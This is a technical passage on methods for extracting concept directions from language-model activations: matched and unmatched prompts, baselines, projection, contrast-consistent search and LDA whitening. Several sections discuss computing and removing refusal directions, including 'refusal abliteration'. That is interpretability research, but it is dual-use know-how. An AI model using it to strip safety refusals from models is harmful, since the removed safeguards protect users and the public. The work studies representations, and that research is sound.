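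Researchers also use the method when the two classes come from different datasets. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) takes 450 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 450 harmless ones from Alpaca, and reads the activation at the last token. All the prompts have the same system prompt and chat format, so the effects of these largely cancel. But the requests are not matched. They may differ between the datasets in topic, sentence form, length and vocabulary, and any average effect of these differences on the activation remains in a⁺ − a⁻.

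The interventions could have succeeded even if much of the vector's length comes from topic. Under the bias formula, the vector contains all of δ however large the gap is, so adding it can still cause refusal. Steering experiments show that the vector includes something that controls refusal, but researchers have to vary the prompts to find out what else it includes.

Harm and refusal are also hard to separate with this contrast, because the model mostly refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal and showed that their effects are separable. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that, in a multilingual model, the absolute cosine between the harm direction and the activation change that accompanies refusal was at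 most 0.10 at every layer. Matching the prompts by topic would not separate harm from refusal, since a harmful and a harmless question about the same chemical still differ in both.

The choice of prompts clearly affects the direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories of prompt that models decline, including hate speech, requests for help with crime, and questions too incomplete to answer. Each direction used 32 such prompts and 32 benign ones. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine of 0.92, but the cosine between crime and incomplete questions was only 0.40. Typical cosines between categories were 0.4 to 0.6.

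Ten of the eleven categories shared one pool of benign prompts, so the differences between their directions must come from the declined prompts. Those differences could reflect different kinds of refusal or just different subject matter, a possibility Joad and colleagues raise. Anything unusual about the shared pool's average context also enters all ten directions with the same sign, which tends to raise the cosines between them and make them look more alike than they are.

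### The case for unpaired prompts

Some harmful requests have no natural harmless counterpart, so a researcher who uses only pairs must leave them out or write a stilted one. Leaving them out makes the estimate δ plus the average of ξ over the remaining contexts. If only Paris and Tokyo had usable pairs, repeating the measurement would not reduce the error of 2 found earlier. Apart from sampling error, unpaired prompts are the better choice whenever this average ξ is longer than the gap a⁺ − a⁻.

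Unpaired prompts can also come from real users or existing datasets, which cover more situations than a researcher is likely to think of. Wider coverage seems to help with refusal. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, Joad and colleagues found that removing a direction computed from a mix of all eleven categories affected refusals much more broadly than removing any single-category direction. In Qwen-7B-Chat, however, one single-category direction did better than the average mix. Both kinds of direction came from unpaired prompts, so the experiment is better evidence for using diverse contexts than for leaving prompts unpaired. A set of pairs that spanned all the categories might have done as well.

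Very few studies directly compare matched and unmatched prompts for the same concept in the same model. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) found that topic-matched prompts gave directions with much less effect on refusal in one 2-billion-parameter model. But the matched vectors were much shorter and the extraction settings differed, so the result does not isolate the effect of matching. A fair test would scale the vectors to equal length and hold everything else fixed. For now, the better evidence comes from experiments that change the baseline or the mix of topics.

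### Choosing a baseline for mathematical concepts

Gangloff had a language model write as many as 90 short texts for each of 201 mathematical concepts, then averaged other models' activations at the last token of each text. A concept's vector is its average activation minus a baseline. The study compared five ways of constructing these vectors on 136 of the concepts. The results below are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at layer 16.

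| Construction | Mean cosine between two concepts' vectors | Separation of a concept's texts from all others | Relative score on an unrelated structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract non-mathematical texts | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Subtract generic mathematics | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Subtract generic mathematics, then project out the mathematics direction | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Subtract generic mathematics, then remove the top ten principal components | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
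| Subtract the mean over all concepts | 0.00 | 0.75 | −0.03 |

Separation is the probability that a text about the concept scores higher on the concept's vector than a text about something else, so 0.5 is chance. The last column is the average score of texts about one structure on an unrelated structure's vector, divided by the average score of the unrelated structure's own texts on that vector. A value of 0.91 means the vector hardly distinguishes the two sets of texts.

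The non-mathematical baseline consists of texts on history, biology, cooking, law and music. Subtracting their mean from the mean for "group" leaves in the vector everything that distinguishes mathematics from those subjects, as the bias formula predicts. Gangloff defined a *mathematics direction* as the mean of generic mathematical texts minus the mean of the non-mathematical ones. Across models, the vectors computed with the non-mathematical baseline had a mean cosine of 0.71 to 0.74 with this direction, so roughly half of their squared length lay along it.

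Generic mathematical texts match the texts about specific concepts more closely, but the vectors for different concepts still had a mean cosine of 0.73. When Gangloff steered the model by adding these vectors at high strength, 94 per cent of the words it wrote were connectives such as "So", "Therefore" and "Then". Neither random directions nor the mathematics direction had this effect. This suggests that the texts about specific concepts also differed from the generic ones in style, using more of the language of derivation, and that the vectors shared this difference.

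Subtracting the mean over all concepts worked best, partly because the contexts were already nearly balanced without any pairs. For every concept, Gangloff requested two texts for each combination of five subfields, three levels of difficulty and three kinds of writing. The rise in separation from 0.60 to 0.75 is better evidence for the method than the mean cosine of zero. The cosine is not evidence, because vectors measured from their common mean must point in different directions on average.

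A baseline also helps define the concept. Being mathematical is part of being a text about groups. A researcher who wants to find mathematics in general text might keep the mathematical component, while one who wants to tell groups from rings should remove it.

### Planting a topic on purpose

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately created a systematic topic imbalance. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, and sorted the instructions into five topic clusters. One training set kept the natural topic proportions, and another of the same size took about 90 per cent of its examples from a single cluster. The steering vector was the mean for the target concept minus the average of all the class means.

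A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. With the skewed data, it fell 46 per cent, from 0.565 to 0.306. The steering vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic direction, so its topic component was about 1.6 times as long as the rest of the vector. Steering harder to strengthen the concept would therefore have strengthened the topic too.

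When the researchers used the topic labels to remove the planted direction, the score rose to 0.583, slightly above the score with natural proportions. This indicates that the planted direction caused the earlier drop. But a 90 per cent skew is much stronger than most accidental skews, so the experiment gives little indication of how much the score would drop on ordinary datasets.

### Substitutes for exact pairs

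Without exact pairs, a researcher can balance topics by giving both classes the same share of each topic, or by computing the difference within each topic and averaging these differences with fixed weights. In the medicine and cooking example, using 25 prompts on each topic in each class removes both the bias and the chance variation in topic, which accounts for 24 of the 100 units in the trace of U. At 50 prompts per class, the squared sampling error falls from 4.12 to 3.16, and the cosine with δ rises from 0.57 to 0.75.

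Balancing assumes that the positive and negative prompts within a topic have otherwise similar contexts. But harmful medical questions, for example, may be shorter than harmless ones or more often in the first person. Every topic must also occur in both classes, because a topic in only one class has no difference to average.

**Regression on known covariates.** Regression can adjust for several measured features at once, including continuous ones such as length. For each prompt, let s be ½ for the positive class and −½ for the negative, and let x list the measured features. The researcher fits

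h = c + sδ + Bx + error

where the constant vector c, the matrix B and the concept shift δ are unknown. The fitted δ is the difference between the classes with x held fixed. This requires x to include every feature that affects the activation and differs on average between the classes. The features must also have the linear effect that the equation assumes, and the same effect in both classes. If every harmful prompt has fewer than 15 words and every harmless one more than 20, the data contain no prompts of equal length to compare, and the estimate depends entirely on extrapolating a straight line.

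A researcher should not adjust for features that the concept itself changes. For example, holding the number of negative words fixed would remove much of the difference between happy and sad reviews. Gangloff faced a related problem when adjusting concept-vector scores, rather than the activations themselves, for word statistics. Before the adjustment, relative scores fell with distance in a graph of mathematical definitions, from 0.42 at three steps to 0.26 at five. The adjustment removed this decline. Regression cannot show whether the vectors reflected only vocabulary or the model represents the structure in a richer way that overlaps with vocabulary.

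Another option is nearest-neighbour matching, which pairs activations after they are collected. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* matches the activations of individual tokens by cosine distance, in batches of 512. The rationale is that similar activations share a token, so subtracting one from the other isolates the effect of the token's context. One experiment matches biomedical answers with general instruction data, and another matches unsafe answers with safe ones. The study then trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors into a few components, on the differences. Its comparisons test the autoencoder and the filtering of components, so they do not show whether matching gives a better estimate of δ.

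Matching can pair activations from different contexts, because an activation contains the concept as well as the context, and the closest negative tends to be one whose context makes it look positive. Suppose five contexts lie at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 along the concept direction, and each has a positive activation 1 above it and a negative activation 1 below it, a difference of 2. The positives are then at −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, and the negatives at −5, −3, −1, 1 and 3. Four of the positives have a negative at the same point, and the fifth is 2 away from its nearest negative, so the average difference after matching is 0.4 instead of 2.

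The loss is smaller if contexts vary little along δ, or if the nearest neighbour matches mostly in other coordinates. It is safer to match on something the concept does not affect, such as a topic label or a description of the situation. Researchers could also remove an estimate of δ from the activations before searching, but if that estimate contains a context gap, removing it also removes the differences the search should match on.

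If q is a unit vector for an unwanted feature, such as a topic, projecting it out replaces the estimate v with v − (q·v)q, which removes the bias along q completely. This method assumes that q captures the feature and that δ is perpendicular to q. If δ has a cosine of 0.6 with q, projection removes 36 per cent of δ's squared length and leaves a vector 37° away from δ. A poor estimate of q can also cause projection to remove part of δ. For example, if most of the medical prompts used to estimate a topic direction are also harmful, q will contain some of the harm direction.

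Projecting out one direction also leaves any bias along other directions. In the experiment by Xenos and colleagues, the topic labels identified the planted direction, and removing it was enough. In Gangloff's study, projecting out the mathematics direction lowered the mean cosine between concepts only from 0.73 to 0.63, because much of what the vectors shared lay along other directions.

Xenos and colleagues also propose a projection that needs no topic labels. It keeps directions along which the target class spreads widely around the common centre and the other concepts spread little. With the planted topic, the projection reduced the vector's cosine with the topic direction to 0.071 and gave a score of 0.543. On the full benchmark, which uses natural data, adding the projection to a plain difference of means raised scores by 0.28 to 0.36 points in three models. This suggests that unwanted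 components are common even when they aren't planted.

This method assumes that variation shared with other concepts is a nuisance, which can be wrong when the concepts are related. Joy and contentment both involve positive feeling, so using one as a background class for the other could remove part of what the researcher wants to find. The average score was 0.811 with ten background concepts and 0.814 with twenty, then declined with fifty. Xenos and colleagues attribute the decline to noise or to concepts correlated with the target.

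## What subtraction within a pair leaves behind

Both members of a matched pair share one context, so matched pairs avoid the context differences between two unrelated classes. The argument that subtraction cancels the shared context has three premises: only the concept changes within the pair, context adds to the activation, and the concept has the same effect in every context. Real prompts violate all three to some degree. Each violation leaves a term in h⁺ − h⁻ that averaging over more pairs does not always remove.

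### Only the concept changes within the pair

Inserting "not" makes "The city of Paris is in France" false. It also makes the sentence longer and adds a word that affects the activation whether or not the sentence is true. If every false sentence in the dataset contains "not", this companion effect is in every pair. The earlier model counted such effects as part of δ. To see them separately, let δ be the effect of the concept alone and κ the effect of whatever changes with it:

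h⁺ − h⁻ = δ + κ + ξ + (e⁺ − e⁻)

The mean of paired differences then approaches δ + κ, and collecting more pairs does not remove κ. Answer letters, a final "Yes" or "No" and sentence length can all produce a κ.

*Counterbalancing* removes a companion effect by reversing its sign in half of the pairs, as with the balanced answer letters in the earlier multiple-choice example. Let sᵢ be +1 if the positive answer in pair i is A and −1 if it is B, with mean s̄. The average difference is δ + s̄κ, apart from ξ and noise, so κ disappears only if the split is exact. If coin flips decide the letters for 50 pairs, s̄ has a standard deviation of 0.14. When κ is five times as long as δ, the leftover s̄κ is then typically 0.7 times as long as δ.

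Researchers can counterbalance negation in the same way. "Paris is not in France" is false, but "Paris is not in China" is true. If they use as many wrong countries as right ones, "not" appears in half of the true sentences and half of the false ones.

Some features that accompany a concept are harder to separate from it. ojorgensen points out that subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love" gives a vector for more love and less hate. If the network represents these as two features rather than opposite ends of one, the vector mixes them. Swapping the words' roles can't separate the features because it would reverse both components. Using several different words in place of "Hate" would dilute the contribution of each.

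A placebo pair can reveal effects that accompany the intended difference between two sentences. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, paired harmful stereotypes with their negations, then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which kept an extra token in the same place but removed the negation. In models with what the researchers call aligned representations, the replacement lowered the scores that measure how coherently a probe treats opposed statements. Scores for other models did not drop. This suggests that the probes in the first group depended on the meaning of "not" and not just on the presence of an extra token.

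The same control works for a mean difference. If the average of "ttt" sentences minus originals points the same way as the average of "not" sentences minus originals, much of the direction probably comes from the insertion. But the control is imperfect, because "ttt" is a strange string that has its own effects, and because it doesn't account for effects of the word "not" that are unrelated to its meaning.

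A steering vector can still work when it includes a companion effect. Braun compared vectors from seven prompt types, which steered about equally well even though they pointed in different directions. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one prompt type also tended to be hard with the others. But a researcher who wants to interpret the direction still has to know what else changed within the pairs.

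### Context adds to the activation

Subtraction removes u because u enters both activations as the same added vector. If context instead multiplies the concept's effect by a factor a, the difference is aδ. This changes the length of the average difference but not its direction, as long as the average of a is positive. Other interactions between context and concept can change the direction as well as the length.

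Normalisation is one source of such interactions. Language models rescale each activation to a standard size before most of their layers. In the simplified example below, normalisation divides a vector by its length. The concept always adds 12 to the second coordinate, and the two contexts differ only in the first.

| h⁺ | h⁻ | Difference before normalisation | Difference after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
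| (9, 12) | (9, 0) | (0, 12) | (0.6, 0.8) − (1, 0) = (−0.4, 0.8) |
| (16, 12) | (16, 0) | (0, 12) | (0.8, 0.6) − (1, 0) = (−0.2, 0.6) |

Context cancels exactly before normalisation. Afterwards, both differences have a component along the context coordinate, because normalisation shrinks h⁺, the longer vector, more than h⁻. Their mean is (−0.3, 0.7), about 23° from the concept's original direction. More pairs from these two contexts would not change this mean.

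The large centre m of real activations reduces this problem. Suppose every activation in the example also has a third coordinate of 100. All four vectors then have nearly the same length, so normalisation divides them by nearly the same number. The concept coordinate of the difference is 0.119 in one context and 0.118 in the other, and every other coordinate is below 0.01 in size. Without a large centre, normalisation would map a weak and a strong version of the same feature to the same point, and ojorgensen guesses that this is why networks have one.

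Interactions can also arise inside the layers. In the forum discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one commenter suggests that features compete for shared components. An attention head copies information between tokens, and its attention weights have a fixed total. A head that carries two features may therefore pass on less of each when both are present. Neurons that respond to both features may also saturate. The activation for one feature would then depend slightly on the other.

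One test for this kind of dependence trains a linear probe to detect when exactly one of two unrelated features is present, such as a speaker's name and the presence of "not". If the two effects only add, a linear rule can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75 per cent. Probes on LLaMA-2-13B exceeded that limit. A commenter who tried a different model with a name and the sentiment of product reviews reached only 75 per cent, so the effect may vary between models or features.

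Researchers can run a simpler check on matched pairs by trying to predict the topic from h⁺ − h⁻, or by regressing the differences on the pair averages (h⁺ + h⁻)/2, and testing the prediction on new pairs. If the prediction succeeds, some context has survived the subtraction, since the average contains context that the difference should not. Noise alone does not produce a correlation if it is independent and equally large in both members, because the noise in the average is then uncorrelated with the noise in the difference.

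### The concept has the same effect in every context

The term ξ includes every context-dependent effect. A large ξ adds variance to the estimate and can make it unclear what the mean represents.

Truth provides a real example. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied affirmative and negated statements on six topics, mainly in LLaMA3-8B. They modelled an activation as

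topic mean + τ t_G + τp t_P

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The other direction, t_P, does the same for affirmative statements but is reversed for negated ones. When the researchers classified statements on a topic left out of training, t_G did well on both kinds. With t_P, accuracy was high for affirmative statements and close to zero for negated ones.

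Let t_G be (1, 0) and t_P be (0, 1.5). Changing a statement from false to true then moves the activation by (2, 3) if the statement is affirmative and by (2, −3) if it is negated. An equal mix gives a mean of (2, 0), which is 56° from both shifts. If three quarters of the pairs are affirmative, the mean is (2, 1.5), which is 19° from the affirmative shift and 93° from the negated one. Adding this mean to the activation of a negated statement would move it very slightly in the true-to-false direction for negated statements.

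The mean difference can be useful even when it doesn't match the shift in any single context. In the example, (2, 0) ranks true above false for both kinds of statement, while a direction learned only from affirmative statements ranks false above true for negated ones. But if the shifts were (0, 3) and (0, −3), the balanced mean would be zero, and an unbalanced mean would point along the shift of whichever group had more pairs.

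The choice of pairs determines which effects appear in each difference. Let g be the effect of the whole sentence being true, r the effect of naming the right country, and k the effect of leaving out "not", and assume that these effects add.

| True sentence | False sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Paris is in China | g + r |
| Paris is not in China | Paris is not in France | g − r |
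| Paris is in France | Paris is not in France | g + k |
| Paris is not in China | Paris is in China | g − k |

The first two rows change the country and the last two change the wording, but the mean is g in both cases. The means match because both sets of pairs contain the same four sentences, and the mean of paired differences equals the difference between the unpaired means. A researcher who uses only the first row gets g + r, and adding more cities does not separate g from r.

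All three effects seem to exist in real models. Using *cities* statements with and without negation, *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) found separate directions in Llama 2-7B for whether the sentence is true, whether it would be true with any negation removed, and whether it contains a negation. The directions are orthogonal because the method forces them to be.

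Researchers can check for opposed shifts by computing the mean difference separately for each type of context, then comparing the cosine between types with the split-half agreement within each type. In the example, the affirmative and negated shifts have a cosine of −0.38, while the agreement within each type would be close to 1 with enough data. Randomly splitting the whole dataset would not reveal the opposition, because both halves would contain the same mix and so agree. Low agreement between individual differences is also a warning sign, but it can come from noise as well as from ξ. Braun attributes much of the unreliability of steering to a single added vector being too simple to approximate how the model represents the behaviour.

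### Contrast-consistent search

*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) shows how the three premises interact when researchers have pairs but no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to find what a model represents as true without using labels for the correct answers. CCS takes a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other. One of the two answers is correct, but CCS does not use information about which one.

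The partners always differ in their last word and in their truth. Let κ be the effect of ending with "Yes" rather than "No", and let sᵢ be +1 if the correct answer to question i is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". Ignoring noise and other interactions,

hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ = κ + sᵢδ

If half of the correct answers are "Yes", the mean of these differences is κ, which gives the direction of the word "Yes" and contains no information about truth.

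Burns and colleagues remove κ by subtracting the mean "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and the mean "No" activation from each "No" activation. If the answers are balanced, the difference between partners is then sᵢδ. These differences have mean zero, so the researchers have to look for truth in how the differences vary.

The subtraction leaves δ intact only if "Yes" and "No" are correct equally often. If 90 per cent of the correct answers were "Yes", it would remove 0.8δ along with κ. Truth would then contribute 0.2δ or −1.8δ to a difference, and its variance would be 36 per cent of what balanced data would give. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their datasets.

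CCS next trains a linear probe whose output p is a number between 0 and 1, read as the probability that a statement is true. For each pair, the training minimises

[p(h⁺) + p(h⁻) − 1]² + min{p(h⁺), p(h⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, is small when one of them is near 0. A probe that gave 1 to every "Yes" and 0 to every "No" would have zero loss, so CCS has to subtract the class means first.

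Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2 per cent accurate. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7. CCS also stayed accurate when Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. In one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8.

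A probe may still respond to the word "Yes" after the subtraction. Sadiekh and colleagues check for this by adding "Yes" and "No" to both a statement and its opposite. Their contradiction index is the product of the two "Yes" probabilities plus the product of the two "No" probabilities. If the probe gives 0.85 to "Yes" after the statement and 0.88 to "Yes" after its opposite, with complementary values for "No", the index is 0.77. This suggests that the probe responds more to the ending than to the content. "Yes" probabilities of 0.92 and 0.14 would give an index of 0.20.

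### How much of the performance comes from the pairs

Most of CCS's accuracy does not seem to depend on its loss function. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, cite a forum analysis of the original results in which classifying questions by the first principal component of the paired differences was about 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS. This simpler method uses the same pairs and subtracts the same class means, but has no consistency loss.

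The formula for variance explains the similarity. Let X and Y be the projections of h⁺ and h⁻ on some direction after the subtraction of the class means. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, write the variance of their difference as

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The two squared terms are large when the projections are far from zero, which corresponds to the confidence part of the CCS loss. The last term increases the variance when paired projections have opposite signs, which corresponds to the consistency part. A direction along which the differences vary widely therefore tends to satisfy both parts.

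Schouten and Bloem tested the two parts of the CCS loss separately on five datasets where CCS worked well. Average accuracy across the datasets ranged from 87 to 100 per cent with the full loss, 81 to 100 per cent with only the confidence loss, and 60 to 70 per cent with only the consistency loss. The consistency loss does worse alone partly because any direction in which activations barely vary will satisfy it, since every probability is close to 0.5. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions of high variance, where consistency is more informative.

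However, the first principal component is not always a good substitute for CCS. On activations at the full stop of *cities* statements, it was 51 per cent accurate, compared with a median of 98 per cent for CCS. The second component reached 97 per cent, so the differences did contain information about truth, but something else varied more.

### When another feature dominates the differences

Farquhar and colleagues put such a feature into the data on purpose. One prompt in each pair called a film review "positive" and the other called the same review "negative". After this label, they added "Banana" to both prompts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both prompts in the rest. Because both prompts in a pair had the same added word, it would cancel in the subtraction if context only added to the activation.

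The distinction between "Banana" and "Shed" did not cancel. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the unsupervised methods fell to chance accuracy on the reviews. The first principal component and a clustering method separated the two words instead. Many CCS probes separated them perfectly, while others did not, depending only on the probe's random starting values.

An interaction between the extra word and the label can explain this. Laurito and colleagues show that if a network represents the combination of word and label along a separate direction, the word still contributes to the difference after the class means are subtracted. This contribution is η for "Banana" and −η for "Shed". In the next example, κ = (10, 0, 0) is the effect of the label, δ = (0, 2, 0) is the effect of truth, and η = (0, 0, 3).

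| Review | Extra word | "Positive" minus "negative" | After subtracting the class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Banana | (10, 2, 3) | (0, 2, 3) |
| Favourable | Shed | (10, 2, −3) | (0, 2, −3) |
| Unfavourable | Banana | (10, −2, 3) | (0, −2, 3) |
| Unfavourable | Shed | (10, −2, −3) | (0, −2, −3) |

In the last column, the variance is 4 along the truth coordinate and 9 along the word coordinate, so the first principal component points along the word coordinate.

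Labels solve the problem in this example. A researcher who knows which reviews are favourable can always put the true member of the pair first, which reverses the signs in the third column for the last two rows. The mean is then exactly (0, 2, 0), because the label and the extra word are balanced across true and false statements. With random assignment, η would average towards zero as the number of pairs grew. Farquhar and colleagues also found that logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments. Their results are much stronger evidence against searching the differences without labels than against averaging them with labels.

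Their next experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion, chosen at random, before the label. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In an instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her view several times. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may not track her beliefs, since a feature for whether her word matches the label would give the same result. That feature is an interaction of the same kind as η.

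They also prove that a probe can reach zero CCS loss without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana, a probe has zero loss if it gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. The proof does not show that a linear probe can compute every such property from real activations. In practice, what CCS finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

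### Removing or finding the unwanted feature

Laurito and colleagues remove such distractions by averaging the two activations in each pair, clustering these averages to group similar pairs, and then subtracting class means and rescaling separately in each cluster. In the table, the two "Banana" rows have a mean difference of (10, 0, 3). Subtracting it leaves (0, 2, 0) and (0, −2, 0), which differ only in truth.

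In Mistral-7B, with random words in the prompts, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 and that of the first principal component from 0.51 to 0.81. Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94. In an experiment by Farquhar's group where Alice's opinion was only implicit, almost half of the CCS probes matched her wrong answers about companies. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this in three other models, where ordinary CCS was already accurate.

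Clustering can also remove the concept. The researchers cluster pair averages because the truth of the label cancels in the average. But both prompts quote the same review, so the average may still depend on whether the review is favourable. If the clusters separated favourable from unfavourable reviews, the first two rows of the table would have a mean of (10, 2, 0). Subtracting it would remove truth and leave only the extra word. The gains in Mistral-7B suggest this was not a major problem there, but it could be in other data.

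Schouten and Bloem try to find all the features that change within pairs. One of their methods finds the directions in which partners have the most negative covariance after centring. In the notation of the pair model, it uses the matrix −(C + Cᵀ), which equals Ξ/2 − 2U. Principal component analysis of the differences uses Ξ + 2E instead, so large independent noise can distort the components. Independent noise affects the covariance between partners only through sampling error.

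The method gives a list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly partners oppose each other along it. If only one feature changes within the pairs, the first eigenvalue should stand out, as it did for Amazon reviews. The eigenvalues were more spread out on the datasets where CCS's accuracy depended on its random starting values.

On COPA, a test of everyday causal reasoning, two eigenvalues stood out. Each question gives an event and two possible causes or effects, and the prompts in a pair choose different ones. The top direction was no better than chance at identifying the correct choice. When Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the strongest activations, they saw that it followed sentiment. For example, when the event was a host serving dinner, it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious." The prompts in a pair differed in sentiment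 as well as correctness, which breaks the premise that only the concept changes. The second direction identified the correct choice with 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 68 per cent for the best CCS run. The researchers could tell from the eigenvalues that the pairs contained more than one contrast, but they had to read examples and check labels to learn which direction was which.

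## What whitening does to the mean difference

Suppose that only the concept changes within each pair, that context has an additive effect on the activation, and that there are enough pairs to know every mean and covariance exactly. The mean of the paired differences is then δ. Even with this ideal data, a linear classifier trained on the same prompts usually gives a different direction.

The concept shift δ is how an activation moves when the concept changes, whereas the classifier's direction is the one along which a single activation can be classified most reliably without its pair.

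### Deriving the LDA direction

A linear classifier scores an activation h by its dot product with a vector w. The average scores of the two classes differ by w·δ, and the scores within a class have variance wᵀWw, where W is the within-class covariance. Fisher's criterion compares the two:

(w·δ)² / (wᵀWw)

To find the best w, let v = W^½w, where W^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is W. The criterion becomes

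(v·W^−½δ)² / ‖v‖²

The ratio depends only on the direction of v and is largest when v is parallel to W^−½δ. Since w = W^−½v, the best w is proportional to W⁻¹δ. The ratio then equals δᵀW⁻¹δ, which *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) calls the Mahalanobis separation.

This argument uses only means and covariances. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Gaussian Mixture Models* (2024) contrasts it with a second derivation of the same formula, which assumes that both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. Under that assumption, no classifier can do better than one that uses W⁻¹δ. If the class covariances differ, Fisher's criterion gives (Σ₊ + Σ₋)⁻¹δ, so W can stand for their average. Under the model of a pair, this average is U + Ξ/4 + E.

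Multiplying activations by W^−½ whitens them, which means that their variance within a class becomes 1 in every direction. Marks and Tegmark interpret their whitened probe as whitening both the activation and the mean difference, then taking their dot product. The two factors of W^−½ combine into W⁻¹. *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (2021) notes that many matrices whiten the same data, because white data stay white when rotated. The angle between δ and a mean difference whitened only once therefore depends on the choice of whitening matrix, but W⁻¹δ does not.

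### An example in two dimensions

Let δ = (2, 0), let the independent noise have variance 1 in every direction, and let the context-dependent shift be zero. Let context vary only along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, with variance 9. The within-class covariance W then has rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5), so W⁻¹δ is (1.1, −0.9), which is about 39° from δ (cosine 0.77).

The second coordinate contains no information about the concept, but it gets almost as much weight as the first because it measures the context. The first coordinate is a sum of concept, context and noise, and the second is the same context plus separate noise. Subtracting some of the second coordinate from the first therefore removes context and leaves the concept's contribution unchanged.

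| Score | Gap between class averages | Variance within a class | Gap² / variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate alone | 2 | 5.5 | 0.73 |
| First minus second | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| First minus 0.82 × second (LDA) | 2 | 1.82 | 2.2 |

Subtracting the whole second coordinate would cancel the context exactly, but it would also add all of that coordinate's noise. The best multiple to subtract is 0.82 (4.5/5.5), the slope for predicting the first coordinate from the second within a class. If the context variance rose from 9 to 99, the multiple would be 0.98 and the angle to δ would grow to 44°. The angle can't exceed 45° in this example, because at that point the context has been removed completely. Whitening therefore partly projects out the context direction, and does so more completely as the context variance grows.

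Marks and Tegmark describe the same geometry for truth. In their hypothetical case, a second feature varies independently of truth, but its direction is not orthogonal to the truth direction. Logistic regression then finds a direction tilted away from the second feature, and so away from the truth direction. They present this as a weakness because their aim is to find the truth direction. They recommend the tilted direction for classifying new statements from the same dataset.

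If W is known, multiplying the LDA direction by W recovers δ, so no information is lost. In the example, W times (0.55, −0.45) is (1, 0). In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use terms from neuroimaging for the two directions. They call the mean difference a *pattern*, the direction in which activations change with the concept, and the classifier's direction a *filter*, the direction used to read the concept from the activations.

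Among vectors of length 1, the filter (the LDA direction) maximises the squared correlation between the score and the class label. The pattern (the direction of δ) maximises this squared correlation multiplied by the total variance of the score. With equally many positive and negative prompts, the product is (w·δ)²/4, which is largest when w points along δ. In the example, going from δ to the LDA direction raises the squared correlation from 0.15 to 0.35 and lowers the variance from 6.5 to 1.7. Activations therefore vary less along the LDA direction, but a larger share of that variation comes from the concept.

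### Three covariances to invert

A researcher can whiten a mean difference using any of at least three covariance matrices, two of which give the same direction.

The *total covariance* T is the covariance of all the activations around their overall mean, ignoring the labels. It includes the within-class variation and also the separation between the classes. With two classes of equal size, each class mean lies δ/2 from the overall mean, so

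T = W + δδᵀ/4

The extra term has rank one, meaning that it adds variance only along a single direction, here that of δ. One might expect this to push the whitened direction away from δ, but it changes only the length. Multiplying T by the LDA direction gives

T(W⁻¹δ) = δ + δ(δᵀW⁻¹δ)/4 = (1 + δᵀW⁻¹δ/4) δ

So T⁻¹δ is W⁻¹δ divided by the number in brackets, which is 1.55 in the example. For classes of unequal size, p(1 − p) replaces the ¼, and the directions still agree.

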